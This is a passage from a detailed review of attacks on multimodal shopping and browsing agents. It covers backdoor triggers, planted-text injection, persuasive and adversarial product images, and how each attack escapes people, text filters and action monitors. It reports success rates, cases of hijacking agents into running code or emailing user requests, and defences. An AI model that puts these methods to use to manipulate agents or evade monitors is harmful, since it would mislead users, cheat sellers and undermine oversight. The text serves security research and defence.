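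Preparing a backdoor and using it may happen years apart and involve different people. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes where an attacker implants a backdoor from what later triggers it. VisualTrap's backdoor is implanted in the training data, and its trigger could be a product cover, a profile picture or a video thumbnail. A website that inspects uploads would have little reason to suspect such a thumbnail, because it is harmless to every model without the backdoor.

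A claim of limited access may apply only to the moment when the attack runs. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) presents an attack that makes a picture more appealing to a model. It describes an attacker who can't see the model's parameters and changes only one image. But the method also uses the competing images, and it repeatedly has the target model choose between them and the altered picture to see whether the altered picture wins. A seller could probably do this with a commercial model, but it requires more than control of one photo.

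A marketplace can restrict what a seller puts on the page, but it can't stop the seller from downloading a model or paying for queries. The access an attack needs at run time is therefore more useful for working out where a website can block it.

### Four kinds of concealment

An attack may need to avoid detection by a person looking at the page, a filter that reads the page's text, a monitor that checks the agent's actions, or a user who sees only the result. One of these may detect an attack that another misses.

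WebInject's pixel changes are hard for a person to see. EIA's transparent fields can leave odd blank spaces, although a careful attacker can fit them into the page almost seamlessly. Some triggers can be visible because they are ordinary objects that wouldn't raise suspicion, such as a vase on a table. Users also often aren't watching the agent. *Mind the Web* (2025) assumes that they hand over a task without continuous oversight, and AdInject argues that visibility to humans matters less in that case.

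Text filters miss some attacks that people would spot at once. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on text and screenshots from six published attacks. Five text filters together caught only about 1% of the text from deceptive pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 75% of the pop-ups from screenshots. The filters caught every EIA text that contained an explicit instruction, but none of the 186 that read like ordinary guidance on a form. WebInject adds no suspicious text for a filter to find. Five image detectors together flagged 13% of its screenshots and 17% of clean ones, so they did no better than guessing.

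An attacker can get past an action monitor by having the agent perform the expected kind of action on the wrong object. AdvAgent, for example, changes only what the agent enters, leaving the operation and the form field the same. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a set of attacks in a simulated online shop. When planted text promoted a product from the category the user wanted, one agent did what the attacker wanted in 71% of runs. The rate fell to 31% for a product from another category and to 6% when the attacker wanted something other than a purchase. A second agent's rates were 79%, 28% and 28%. The requests closest to the user's own task were the most successful, and they would also be the hardest to spot from the agent's actions.

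A monitor could instead check who supplied the element that the agent is about to use. The system in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) requires the user's consent before an agent acts on a third party's element. That should expose a click on an outside advert. It would probably not help with a seller's photo that the shop serves as part of its own page.

The user may notice nothing if the agent still completes the task, which StakeBench calls "stealthy parasitism". Its attacks against users succeeded in about half of runs, but only about 19% of runs significantly disrupted the user's task. SeeAct also usually carried on normally after typing information into EIA's fake fields. A user who asked for a cheap lamp and received one has no reason to investigate, even if the agent passed over a better lamp. The seller who lost the sale is even less likely to find out.

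### The attacks compared

The last two columns of this table are partly inferred from how each attack works, because few studies tested all four kinds of observer.

| Attack | Needed in advance | Needed when it runs | Often hidden from | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTrap | Some of the training data | An image on the screen | People, text filters | A monitor that checks where clicks land |
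| BEAT | Ability to retrain and publish a model | An everyday object in view | People, text filters | A monitor, or a user who sees the result |
| WebMirage | Weights and the agent's code | One image on the page | People, text filters | A user who checks the agent's choice |
| WebInject | Weights | The page's code | People, text filters | A monitor, if the click doesn't fit the task |
| EIA | No access to the model | The page's code | People, users who see only the result | A text filter, if the wording is explicit |
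| AdvAgent | Queries to the agent | The page's code | People | A filter that reads the code, or a user who checks the order |
| TRAP | Competing images and queries to the model | One image | People, text filters, monitors | Someone who knows what the product looks like |
| Pop-ups | No access to the model | The page's code | Text filters | Anyone looking at the screen |
| AdInject | No access to the model | One advert | Users who see only the result | Anyone looking at the screen |

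More access doesn't guarantee better concealment. Pop-ups, for which Liu and colleagues cite a success rate of 86%, need no access to the model but are plainly visible. WebInject is almost invisible but needs both the model's weights and control of the page. AdvAgent doesn't use the weights, yet it is invisible to people because it puts its text in parts of the page's code that the browser doesn't display.

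### What a seller, an advertiser and a website owner can do

A marketplace seller can't normally edit the page's code, which rules out WebInject, EIA and AdvAgent. But the seller controls the listing's photo and description, and can look up competitors' photos. In a small StakeBench test, an agent chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi. It picked the 15-pack 10% of the time at first, and 77% of the time after researchers added false promotional cues to that pack's picture. When the listing also had a low rating, the agent picked it 23% of the time.

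In another StakeBench test, an attack using planted text succeeded 97% of the time when the agent started at the text and 71% when it started from the shop's homepage. The researchers think the difference arose because the agent sometimes failed before it reached the text. If so, agents that are better at long tasks will encounter more attacks.

An advertiser can place adverts on many websites at once and may need only one click. The link can lead to a page that the advertiser owns and can edit, so an attack that begins with control of one advert can gain the access that EIA needs. Some advertisers start with more access than AdInject assumes, because many real pages run third-party scripts, which can add or change page elements.

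A website owner could use almost any of these attacks but often has simpler ways to cheat. For example, a dishonest shop can ask for a card number at checkout and never send the goods. At a reputable shop, the more likely attacker is someone who has broken into the site or contaminated its software. An agent that searches dozens of unfamiliar shops for the lowest price is more likely to meet a dishonest owner than one that stays on a single well-known site.

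## Can an ordinary-looking picture change what an agent chooses?

A lamp seller who controls only the product photo can try to make an agent prefer their lamp by using warmer light or a more stylish background. A natural-looking change made to alter a model's judgement is called a semantic manipulation.

TRAP's designers made the boldest claim for such pictures, reporting that their method worked every time. When another team tried it in a simulated shop, agents chose the products it was used on slightly less often. Later experiments with better image editors give stronger evidence that attractive pictures sway models, but the same pictures also swayed people, so it is harder to say whether they count as attacks.

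### How TRAP redraws a picture

Kang and colleagues designed the TRAP attack for an agent that chooses one of several pictures. The attacker replaces one picture with a redrawn version whose embedding is closer to that of an appealing idea, such as luxury.

A diffusion model does the redrawing. These models learn to draw by learning to remove noise. During training, software takes a picture $x_{t-1}$ and blends in a little random noise $\epsilon$:

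$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon$$

If $\beta$ is 0.02, each step keeps about 99% of every pixel value and adds noise with a typical size of 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1. After enough steps only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps one at a time. To redraw an existing photo, the software adds some noise and the network removes it, while an embedding guides what appears. The rough layout stays the same, but many details change.

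TRAP looks for a guiding embedding $e'$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lambda_2\,\bigl(1 - \cos(e', t)\bigr) + \lambda_3\,\|d' - d\|^2$$

LPIPS measures how different the new picture $x'$ looks from the original $x$. It compares the activations the two pictures produce in a trained neural network, and this comparison matches human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel one. The cosine term shrinks as the embedding of $x'$ gets closer to $t$, the embedding of the attacker's phrase. The last term preserves the item's identity. A small network extracts $d$, the part of the embedding unrelated to the phrase, such as the item's colour and structure, and the term grows if $d$ changes. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set how much each term counts. With too little weight on identity, pictures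 of different apples might all become more like the same generic apple.

Kang and colleagues also compute a map of where the edit should be strongest. But the method, as the paper describes it, then averages the map into a single number. That number can make the whole edit stronger or weaker, but it can't focus the edit on one part of the picture.

### Why a small gain in similarity might matter

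The method assumes that agents favour pictures whose embeddings are close to a relevant phrase. If an agent really ranked pictures this way, a small gain could go a long way. CLIP's formula for matching texts to an image also works in reverse, with one text $t$ and several candidate images:

$$P(\text{image } i \mid t) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(u_i, t)}}{\sum_k e^{\,s\cos(u_k, t)}}$$

Suppose four product photos have similarities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 to the phrase, and the scale $s$ is 100. Their shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the last seller raises their photo's similarity to 0.28, its share rises from 3% to 64%, and the former leader's share falls to 24%.

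But the models that TRAP targeted choose differently, by processing all four pictures together with the instruction and writing an answer. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, so some of CLIP's similarity information probably reaches its language model, but how much it affects the answer has to be tested. Kang and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations and say that it may hold less well for future systems.

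### What 100% success meant

Kang and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 captioned photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. In each test, a model saw four pictures side by side and chose one. The researchers repeated each test 100 times with the pictures in random order, because models often favour a particular position. They tried three open-weight models: LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B.

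| Method | LLaVA | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting picture | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| SPSA (pixel changes) | 36% | 27% | 22% |
| Bandit (pixel changes) | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Redrawing without optimisation | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| TRAP | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TRAP counted a picture as a success if the model chose it more often than the one time in four expected from random guessing. A picture chosen in 26 of its 100 trials would count, so a success does not mean that the model always chose the picture.

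TRAP also makes a pass easier to get by testing pictures repeatedly on the target model and stopping once one does well enough. If the model picks a picture of exactly average appeal one time in four in the long run, that picture will still pass by luck, winning more than 25 of 100 trials, about 45% of the time. An attacker who can try five such pictures has about a 95% chance that at least one passes, and TRAP allowed up to 20 rounds. This only matters if the researchers counted success on the same trials that ended the search, which the paper leaves unclear. Luck also can't explain everything, since the paper reports that TRAP's success rate stayed high when the researchers raised the threshold.

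The researchers deliberately started with poor pictures, generating each one from an unflattering description and checking that the model rarely chose it. They considered this a hard starting point, which was true for the pixel-changing methods because tiny changes leave a bad picture looking bad. A method that can redraw the whole picture has an easier job, since almost any competent new version would be an improvement. A seller with a blurry photo could get the same benefit by retaking it. The test therefore doesn't show that TRAP can make a good photo beat other good photos.

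Kang and colleagues describe the edits as imperceptible to people, but they report no test with human viewers. The claim is doubtful because the method redraws the image, and its objective discourages visible changes but sets no firm limit on them.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Kang and colleagues' paper in 2025. By then they had expanded their tests. Their conference slides list six models, including GPT-4o, as well as two more image collections and two more rival attacks. Testing a wider range of models makes the result more general, but it doesn't change what counts as a success.

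### TRAP in a simulated shop

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Dominik Seip and Matthias Hein tested TRAP in a more realistic setting. They built a web shop that displayed five products in a row, all from one fashion category, such as watches or handbags. An agent opened a browser, found the shop, searched for the category and chose a product. They altered 40 product photos and showed each one 25 times per system prompt, five times in each position, with different competitors. They used four open-weight models and five system prompts, most of them adapted from real agents.

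The agents chose the target product 20.7% of the time with unaltered photos, close to the one in five expected by chance, and 17.6% of the time with TRAP's photos. TRAP did worse than the original photo in all twelve comparisons by model and type of prompt, with rates from 11.7% to 20.4%. Seip and Hein think the redrawn photos often looked unnatural and say the products' appearance had noticeably changed.

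The re-test used four models that had not appeared in the original paper's tests, and it started from ordinary product photos instead of deliberately bad ones. Seip and Hein ran TRAP's search in its original form, with four-way contests, and placed the pictures in the shop only after the search had finished. A poor result could therefore mean that the search had failed or that the pictures it produced lost their advantage on a real page. Seip and Hein let the search stop early only when a picture beat chance by at least 20 percentage points, a stricter requirement than Kang and colleagues had set.

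According to Seip and Hein, the original test was much easier for the attacker than the shop. Its competing pictures also came from a diffusion model, all four candidates shared the same description, and the model only had to answer with a letter. In the shop, the competing pictures were real photos of unrelated products, and the agent had to find its choice on a full page and act on it.

Seip and Hein had some interest in the outcome, since they were comparing TRAP with their own attack, PRAC. They also had to choose TRAP's settings, and a team that knew the method better might have got better results. Even so, a method with a reported success rate of 100% should do better than no attack. Kang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

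The shop experiment also casts doubt on the idea that agents choose a product more often when its photo is closer to a flattering phrase. Seip and Hein used the CLIP-based attack by Wu and colleagues, which had fooled GPT-4V in 2024, to push product photos towards descriptions of good quality. The agents chose those products 19.7% of the time, about as often as before.

Products differed widely around the 20.7% average. The agents consistently favoured some unaltered items and passed over others, so something about a listing clearly affects their choices, but TRAP did not identify what it is.

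### Better pictures, judged by nine models

*Visual Persuasion* takes a more direct approach. Its researchers didn't assume that they knew what models like. They edited pictures, recorded which ones the models chose, and worked backwards. The paper describes choices between two pictures with a standard formula from the study of preferences:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_a - U_b)}}$$

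Here $U$ is a picture's appeal to the model. The model chooses each of two equally appealing pictures half the time. If it chooses one 75% of the time, the gap in appeal is about 1.1. The CLIP formula reduces to this one when there are two pictures and $U$ is the scaled similarity to a phrase. So TRAP in effect guesses what $U$ is, while *Visual Persuasion* measures the effects of $U$.

The researchers used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, finding a house, booking a hotel and hiring a job candidate. The job candidates were computer-generated. One of Google's image models edited each picture to make it more appealing without changing the item itself. The researchers then refined the editing instructions over many rounds, using a language model to compare versions and explain what the losing picture lacked. They tried three ways of organising this feedback. They invented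 one, competitive visual prompt optimisation (CVPO), in which two versions compete until neither has a clear advantage. They adapted the other two, VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD) and VisualTextGrad (VTG), from methods for improving text.

Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose one picture from each pair. All three have since had successors. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded answers that changed with the order. This removes choices that depended only on position, but it also drops pairs where the model had no firm preference, so the remaining choices may look more decisive than an agent's would be.

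Models chose a picture 20 to 40 percentage points more often after a single edit. Further optimisation often added another 10 to 30 points with CVPO and VFD, but less with VTG. The table shows the average of the paper's results for the nine models beside its results for people. Each type of picture competed against the other two, so a viewer with no preference would choose each type 50% of the time.

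| Method | Viewers | Original | Edited once | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPO | Models | 28% | 55% | 70% |
| CVPO | People | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| VFD | Models | 28% | 53% | 73% |
| VFD | People | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| VTG | Models | 30% | 57% | 67% |
| VTG | People | 30% | 62% | 62% |

Under CVPO, all nine models favoured the optimised pictures. Qwen3-VL was the most responsive, choosing originals 22% of the time and optimised pictures 73% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the least responsive, at 33% and 67%. Only Gemini 3 Flash supplied feedback during optimisation, but the pictures worked about as well on the other eight models. A seller could therefore tune a photo on one model without knowing which model a customer's agent uses.

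Some sellers might not need to tune anything. The researchers had a language model summarise what the successful edits had in common, then turned the summary into a single editing instruction. This instruction beat the simple edit in three of the four tasks, tested on 20 new pictures per task. For products it worked only when the researchers wrote a separate summary for each category, presumably because a backpack and a bed benefit from different edits. Even then, the gain over a simple edit was small (59% against 56%).

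### People liked the pictures too

In the experiment behind the table, 64 people each made 30 choices, and they preferred edited pictures to originals about as strongly as the models did. This complicates the idea that these pictures exploit a weakness in AI. People's preference was strongest for job candidates. Under CVPO, they chose the original portraits 19% of the time and the optimised ones 72% of the time. For products, the figures were 38% and 60%.

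When all the pictures had been optimised, models showed clear preferences among them but people did not. On average, the models chose CVPO's pictures 70% of the time, VFD's 60% and VTG's 19%. A group of 50 people chose them 52%, 48% and 51% of the time, with no statistically significant differences. The researchers warn that their human studies were too small to detect slight preferences, but 1,600 human choices should have been enough to reveal a preference close to the strength of the models'. Models and people therefore seem to share a basic preference for better pictures, while the later rounds of optimisation also added features that matter mainly to models.

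It's less clear that the edits changed only the presentation. The summaries of successful edits mention houses that gained patios, pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens and lost nearby power lines. Hotels gained velvet armchairs and marble tables, and job candidates swapped casual clothes for business suits. A model has good reason to prefer a house with a pool, but the pool in the edited picture doesn't exist. The paper acknowledges that some edits added features of real value and that the line between presentation and substance can be fuzzy.

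To check that the items were still the same, the researchers asked people to match each original with its optimised version. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of which showed people. This is good evidence that the items remained recognisable, but not that the edited pictures represented them accurately. Someone can match two photos of a house even if a pool has been added to one of them.

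The models in *Visual Persuasion* also saw only two pictures and a short instruction, without the prices, reviews and delivery times an agent would see on a real shopping site. Wu and colleagues had already found that accurate text next to a small photo weakens the photo's influence. Because the listings differed only in looks, the effects in *Visual Persuasion* are probably larger than those an agent's user would experience.

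### Evening the pictures out

The researchers also tested a remedy, image normalisation. Before the choosing model sees a pair of pictures, an image editor evens out differences that shouldn't matter for the task, such as lighting or background. For example, if one lamp is shown on a marble table at sunset and another against a white wall, the editor might put both in similar rooms in similar light.

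Running the editor three times moved the models' choices closer to an even split than running it once, but some of the advantage remained. Reordering the pictures also changed the models' choices more often, as one would expect if the models had less basis for choosing.

People's preference for the optimised pictures was also weaker after normalisation. Forty people judged pairs after three rounds of normalisation and chose the optimised picture 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. People who saw pairs that had not been normalised chose it 66% to 83% of the time.

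However, normalisation may make an honest seller's photo look better than the product does, because the editor gave the original pictures some of the qualities of their optimised rivals while making the optimised ones more like the originals. The editor also has to decide which differences are irrelevant, which isn't obvious for a sofa or a hotel room. If a seller has painted a pool into the garden, an editor that leaves the pool alone misses the main deception, and one that adds a matching pool to a competing listing's photo makes things worse. An agent that compares dozens of products would also need a lot of extra image editing, and the experiments didn't include sellers who design their photos to survive normalisation.

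### A false badge on a shopping agent

In the StakeBench test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, false promotional cues on a photo, such as fake bestseller badges, made an agent far more likely to choose the 15-pack. Wang and colleagues did not change the listing's text. The agent was BrowserUse, an open-source system running on GPT-5, and its task was to find the best option in a working copy of an online shop.

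The agent chose the 15-pack in 3 of 30 runs without the badge and 23 of 30 with it, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Most of the gain came from the 12-pack, which fell from 21 choices to 6. When the 15-pack had both the badge and a low rating, the agent chose it in 7 of 30 runs. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the badge still had some effect, but the difference between 3 and 7 could easily be luck. They also don't report how often the agent chose the 15-pack with a low rating and no badge, the comparison that would show whether the badge mattered.

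The study covers one agent and one brand of cola, and the researchers call it small-scale. It still fills a gap left by *Visual Persuasion*, because this agent worked through a shop with ordinary listings. Unlike attractive lighting, the badge makes a factual claim that the product sells well, and the agent seems to have read it correctly and believed it. A human shopper might have done the same, though the researchers didn't test that.

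The rating result is uncertain, but it suggests that agents weigh a picture against other evidence. A shop could easily strengthen that evidence, because it knows which of its products are really bestsellers.

### Changing the picture and the description together

Sellers usually supply both an item's photo and its description. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) changed both to reinforce the same message. They used a language model to reword the description without adding false information, and made changes to the picture that were too small for people to notice. After each attempt, they used the agent's choice to try to improve the next one.

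Each test page showed eight films or eight products, all of which met the user's request, so random choice would pick each item 12.5% of the time. The researchers ran 100 rounds for each figure in the table.

| Model | Films: text only → text and picture | Products: text only → text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% → 59% | 67% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53% → 56% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% → 32% | 33% → 41% |
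| Pixtral Large | 38% → 40% | 17% → 21% |

Most of the effect came from changing the words. Adding the altered picture increased the effect in seven of the eight comparisons, but by only 3.5 percentage points on average, and with 100 rounds, a difference of that size in any single comparison could easily be chance. The paper presents the combination as a major advance over changing only one of them, but its own results give little support for that claim.

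In a separate test, the researchers altered only the picture, to suggest something many shoppers search for, such as a material or brand. GPT-4.1 chose the target item 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%. GPT-4.1's small shift is surprising because similar changes had a much larger effect on what it reported seeing. When the researchers altered photos to make it mistake an apple for an orange, or a bus for a train, its descriptions matched the intended mistake 62.5% of the time.

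An older attack that adds superlatives to the description got GPT-4.1 to choose the target product 70% of the time, nearly as often as rewording the description and altering the picture together (71%). The combined changes were much harder to detect. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight items was manipulated and asked it to find that item, it identified the descriptions with added superlatives 98% of the time and the combined changes 26% of the time. It found the reworded text alone in 18.5% of cases and the altered picture alone in 20%, so changing both made an item somewhat easier to spot. GPT-4.1 had also written the reworded descriptions, which may have made it a poor judge of them. The researchers didn't ask people to look for the manipulated item.

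### Where advertising ends and attack begins

*Visual Persuasion* and a paper by Kang and colleagues both describe pictures that make a model more likely to choose an item. *Visual Persuasion* says that its edits are not adversarial and typically involve no intent to deceive. Kang and colleagues treat any picture that shifts an agent's preferences as a security problem, and argue that a robust agent should stick to its original objectives.

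The easiest way to separate acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones is by whether they are honest. A photo of a lamp on a marble table still shows the lamp the buyer will receive, but a false bestseller badge or a pool that doesn't exist misleads both people and agents. By this standard, some of the successful pictures in *Visual Persuasion* are false advertising, even though the study was designed to change only the presentation.

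Whether a photo is honest doesn't settle every case. A seller could take a thousand truthful photos, show them all to a popular model and upload the one it picks most often. Companies do much the same with human customers when they test different versions of an advert. If the winning photo also appeals to people, one could argue that the agent has done its job, since it chose what its user would have chosen. That argument is fairly convincing for a sofa, where looks are part of what the buyer is paying for, but much weaker for printer paper. Many people would also hope that an agent is less swayed by attractive photos than they are, and would be annoyed to learn that theirs had paid extra because a product was nicely lit.

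There is a stronger case for calling a change an attack when it works only on the model. Pixel changes that people can't see, for example, can't tell the user anything useful. *Visual Persuasion* found a milder example in its later rounds of optimisation, where the models had strong preferences between pictures that people liked about equally. A trick that works on one model may also affect every customer whose agent uses that model, whereas human shoppers have different tastes and sometimes learn to ignore an advert.

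Harm to the user would be another reasonable test, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. Seip and Hein left out prices so that the agents wouldn't just pick the cheapest item. All eight items on Jiang and colleagues' pages satisfied the request, and no one pack of Diet Pepsi is the right choice. In such cases the user may lose almost nothing, and the harm falls mainly on the sellers whose products the agent passed over. None of these studies measured how much more an agent would pay, or how much quality it would give up, for an item with a better picture.

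Users can reduce a picture's influence by making specific requests. If a user asks for "the best" cola, the agent has to decide what that means, and a picture can affect its decision. A badge on the 15-pack has much less influence if the user asks for the cheapest 12-pack with at least four stars. Urgency and authorisation also mattered in one StakeBench test, which used planted text instead of pictures. An attack succeeded 78% of the time when the user was in a hurry and had authorised the agent to complete the purchase. Removing the hurry lowered the rate to 61%, and removing the authorisation lowered it to 66%.

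## Can changes too small to see redirect an agent?

A seller can also alter a photo's pixels too slightly for shoppers to notice, without changing its lighting or background. In two studies from 2026, agents chose the attacker's item more than 80% of the time when the attacker had the weights of the agent's model. Without the weights, an attacker can often change how a commercial model describes an image, but researchers have had far less success in controlling what the model does.

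### Image hijacks and malicious image patches

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, showed that a slightly altered picture could make LLaVA write a sentence of the attacker's choosing, whatever the user asked. They tested each picture on 1,000 requests they had not used to make it. The model wrote the exact sentence 99% of the time when no colour value changed by more than 8/255, 94% of the time at 4/255, and never at 2/255. Another picture made the model copy the user's request into a command that would email it to the attacker, which worked 73% of the time at 8/255. Planting a false belief was much harder, and a picture meant to convince the model that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome succeeded on only 5% of questions at 8/255.

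Someone attacking an agent usually controls only part of what the model sees, so the researchers also tried altering one square of the image, with no limit on how much its pixels could change. When the square stayed in one place, covering 7% of the image was enough for the attack to succeed 95% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to reach the same success rate.

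*MIP against Agent* applied the idea to agents that operate a Windows computer. The altered picture took up about a seventh of the screen and made the agent write a complete short program, which the agent's software then ran. A picture computed for one task on one screen always worked in that setting. It worked in 31% to 100% of attempts with other tasks on the same screen, but never on other screens. Pictures computed on 12 screens and 12 tasks together worked on new screens and tasks in 75% to 100% of attempts. One such picture controlled three versions of the Llama 3.2 Vision model more than 90% of the time, but failed on a fourth version that was the same size as one of the three.

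### Drawing attention to one product

A seller can't aim for one fixed command, because the click that selects their product depends on where the shop displays it. PRAC, the attack in Seip and Hein's *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoids this problem by increasing the model's attention to one product photo instead of forcing a particular output.

Attention is something researchers can measure. As a language model writes each word, it gives every earlier piece of its input a weight, which controls how much information it takes from that piece. The weights add up to 1. Each layer of the model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. PRAC compares the weight on the pieces of one photo, $P$, with the weight on the pieces of the whole screenshot, $V$:

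$$r = \frac{\sum_{v \in P} \alpha_{v}}{\sum_{v \in V} \alpha_{v}}$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the weight that one head gives to piece $v$ while the model writes one word. If a head puts 30% of its weight on the screenshot and 3% on the photo of a lamp, $r$ is 0.1. PRAC alters the photo to raise the average logarithm of $r$ across many words and heads. Because of the logarithm, raising $r$ from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.2 to 0.4, so the average favours a broad effect over a huge effect on a few heads. The average also covers every position in the product grid and a changing set of competing products, since the seller controls neither.

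Seip and Hein tested PRAC in the fashion shop where they had tested TRAP, limiting the changes to 8/255. Agents built on four open-weight models chose the target product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when its photo was unaltered. A rival method that pushed the model towards a fixed written answer reached 61.1%. Some agents normally chose the first product, but PRAC largely overrode that tendency.

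The altered photo's share of the attention on the screenshot rose from about 6% to 21%. Most of the models' attention therefore still went to the rest of the page, but a fifth was apparently enough to decide most choices. Attention also went along with choice on unaltered pages. The chosen product's average attention rank was between 1.4 and 2.2, compared with 3 for a random choice among five. This fits the idea behind PRAC, although a model might also give a product more attention because it already favours it.

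The shop displayed no prices, so an agent had little information besides the pictures and names. Seip and Hein also built a booking site with eight listings, smaller photos, and details such as prices and ratings. PRAC raised the target's selection rate there from 11.2% to 50.5% on average, but results varied widely between models. Qwen3-VL chose the target 89% of the time and GLM-4.6V 26%. A tighter limit on pixel changes also weakened the attack. In a test with 12 products and Qwen3-VL, halving the limit to 4/255 cut success from 99% to 60% when the agent wrote out its reasoning, and from 86% to 36% when it gave only an action.

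### Keeping control when the page changes

WebMirage, an attack by Han and colleagues, targets the agent's clicks. They explain that the agent's software labels each element on the page and later extracts a command from the model's answer. Either step can make an altered image fail.

The labels can change whenever the page does, so an attacker can't aim for a fixed number. Han and colleagues therefore computed each image using many versions of a page, with different competitors and positions. Each version had its own labels, and they set the target answer to match.

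Command extraction causes a different problem for attackers. The software discards most of the model's answer, so an attack that tries to dictate all of it is aimed mostly at words that have no effect. Han and colleagues analysed the agents' code to find which parts of an answer reach the browser, and targeted only those. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to about 10 on average and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

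The 91.9% is an average over four agent setups and 2,250 tasks, on 13 public websites and in a test shop. The strongest earlier method, Chameleon, reached 17.4%. It targets a single fixed command, so if the labels change, the click can land on the wrong element. On the public websites, the researchers swapped the images only in their own browser, so no real shop or customer received the altered versions.

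Several choices make this figure hard to compare with PRAC's. The limit on changes was 16/255, twice PRAC's. With a limit of 8/255, success on retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 73.2%. The researchers also kept only tasks in which the agent picked an item other than the target when the image was unaltered, so the success rate without the attack was zero by design. The 91.9% comes from page arrangements they had used while preparing the images.

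New arrangements made little difference, however. The attack's success rate against SeeAct fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5 to 8 points on home-services sites, where the attack was already weakest. Photos there are often small, and users tend to ask for something a photo can't show, such as a babysitter's experience. Once SeeAct had clicked the attacker's item, it nearly always completed the purchase or booking.

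Most of the six models in the WebMirage study date from 2023 and 2024. PRAC provides some evidence on newer models, reaching 67% on Qwen3.5-9B even though the attack could act on only a quarter of that model's layers.

### What reduced the effect

Han and colleagues tried several countermeasures against WebMirage. The middle column shows how often the agents still completed ordinary tasks they had previously got right.

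| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Moderate random noise | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Strong random noise | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Detector for planted text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparison with separate image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Check for risky actions | 100% | 91.9% |

The last three did little because they check for signs that WebMirage needn't produce. The page contains no planted text, a captioning model can still describe the picture as the same product, and clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent.

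The researchers also replaced the simple labels with random six-character codes, which an attacker preparing an image in advance can't predict. The attack's success rate on retail tasks dropped from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks, so it's hard to call this a defence. A model trained to use such codes might do better, though nobody knows whether the protection would last.

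Compression was much more effective against PRAC. At the same JPEG quality, PRAC's average success fell from 87% to 23%, close to the clean baseline. Many websites compress the photos that sellers upload, so some may already block much of this attack by accident. When Seip and Hein took compression into account while preparing the images, success recovered to 41%. WebMirage may have survived compression better because its pixel changes were larger, but the two studies also used different models and pages.

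Asking the agent to reconsider its choice reduced PRAC's success from 93% to 67% on Qwen3-VL, but by about 13 percentage points or less on the other three models.

### Would people notice?

A limit such as 8/255 is only a rough guide to visibility. Seip and Hein say people might mistake one of their altered photos for a low-quality image. That wouldn't necessarily worry a seller, because shoppers often see poor photos.

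Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured visibility more directly in *MIRAGE*. Their attack is confined to an area such as an advertising slot, about 300 by 300 pixels or roughly a tenth of the screenshot. A diffusion model redraws this area slightly, and the attack then adds faint changes to its darkest pixels, where people are less likely to notice them. The researchers tested it on 163 tasks with screenshots of real websites. SeeAct, running on four open-weight models, described the attacker's action as its next step in 95% to 98% of tasks, and also picked the matching element on the page in 70% to 97%. But the method starts from a screenshot of the whole page, and a real advertiser would have to guess what else the page will show.

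MIRAGE scored 0.068 on LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that TRAP also uses, where a lower score means a smaller difference. Pop-ups scored 0.093, EIA 0.209 and WebInject 0.275. On total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so detects grain, MIRAGE scored 0.037, slightly worse than EIA's 0.035 and better than WebInject's 0.066. These scores don't show whether a person would notice the changes. Pop-ups are easy to see but had the second-lowest LPIPS score, presumably because they leave most of the page unchanged.

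The researchers also showed 30 people ten pairs of screenshots each and asked which one in each pair looked malicious. People picked MIRAGE's screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the paper's table, or 8 according to its text. Either count is a good result for MIRAGE, but the other screenshot always came from a rival attack, such as a pop-up or a block of planted text, so MIRAGE only had to look less suspicious than that. A comparison with the untouched page would have better tested whether people can spot the change.

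### Attacking a model without its weights

PRAC, WebMirage and MIRAGE all need a model's weights to prepare the image. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental limitation of such attacks, because outsiders don't have the weights of commercial products. The limitation protects an agent less if anyone can download a model closely related to the agent's own.

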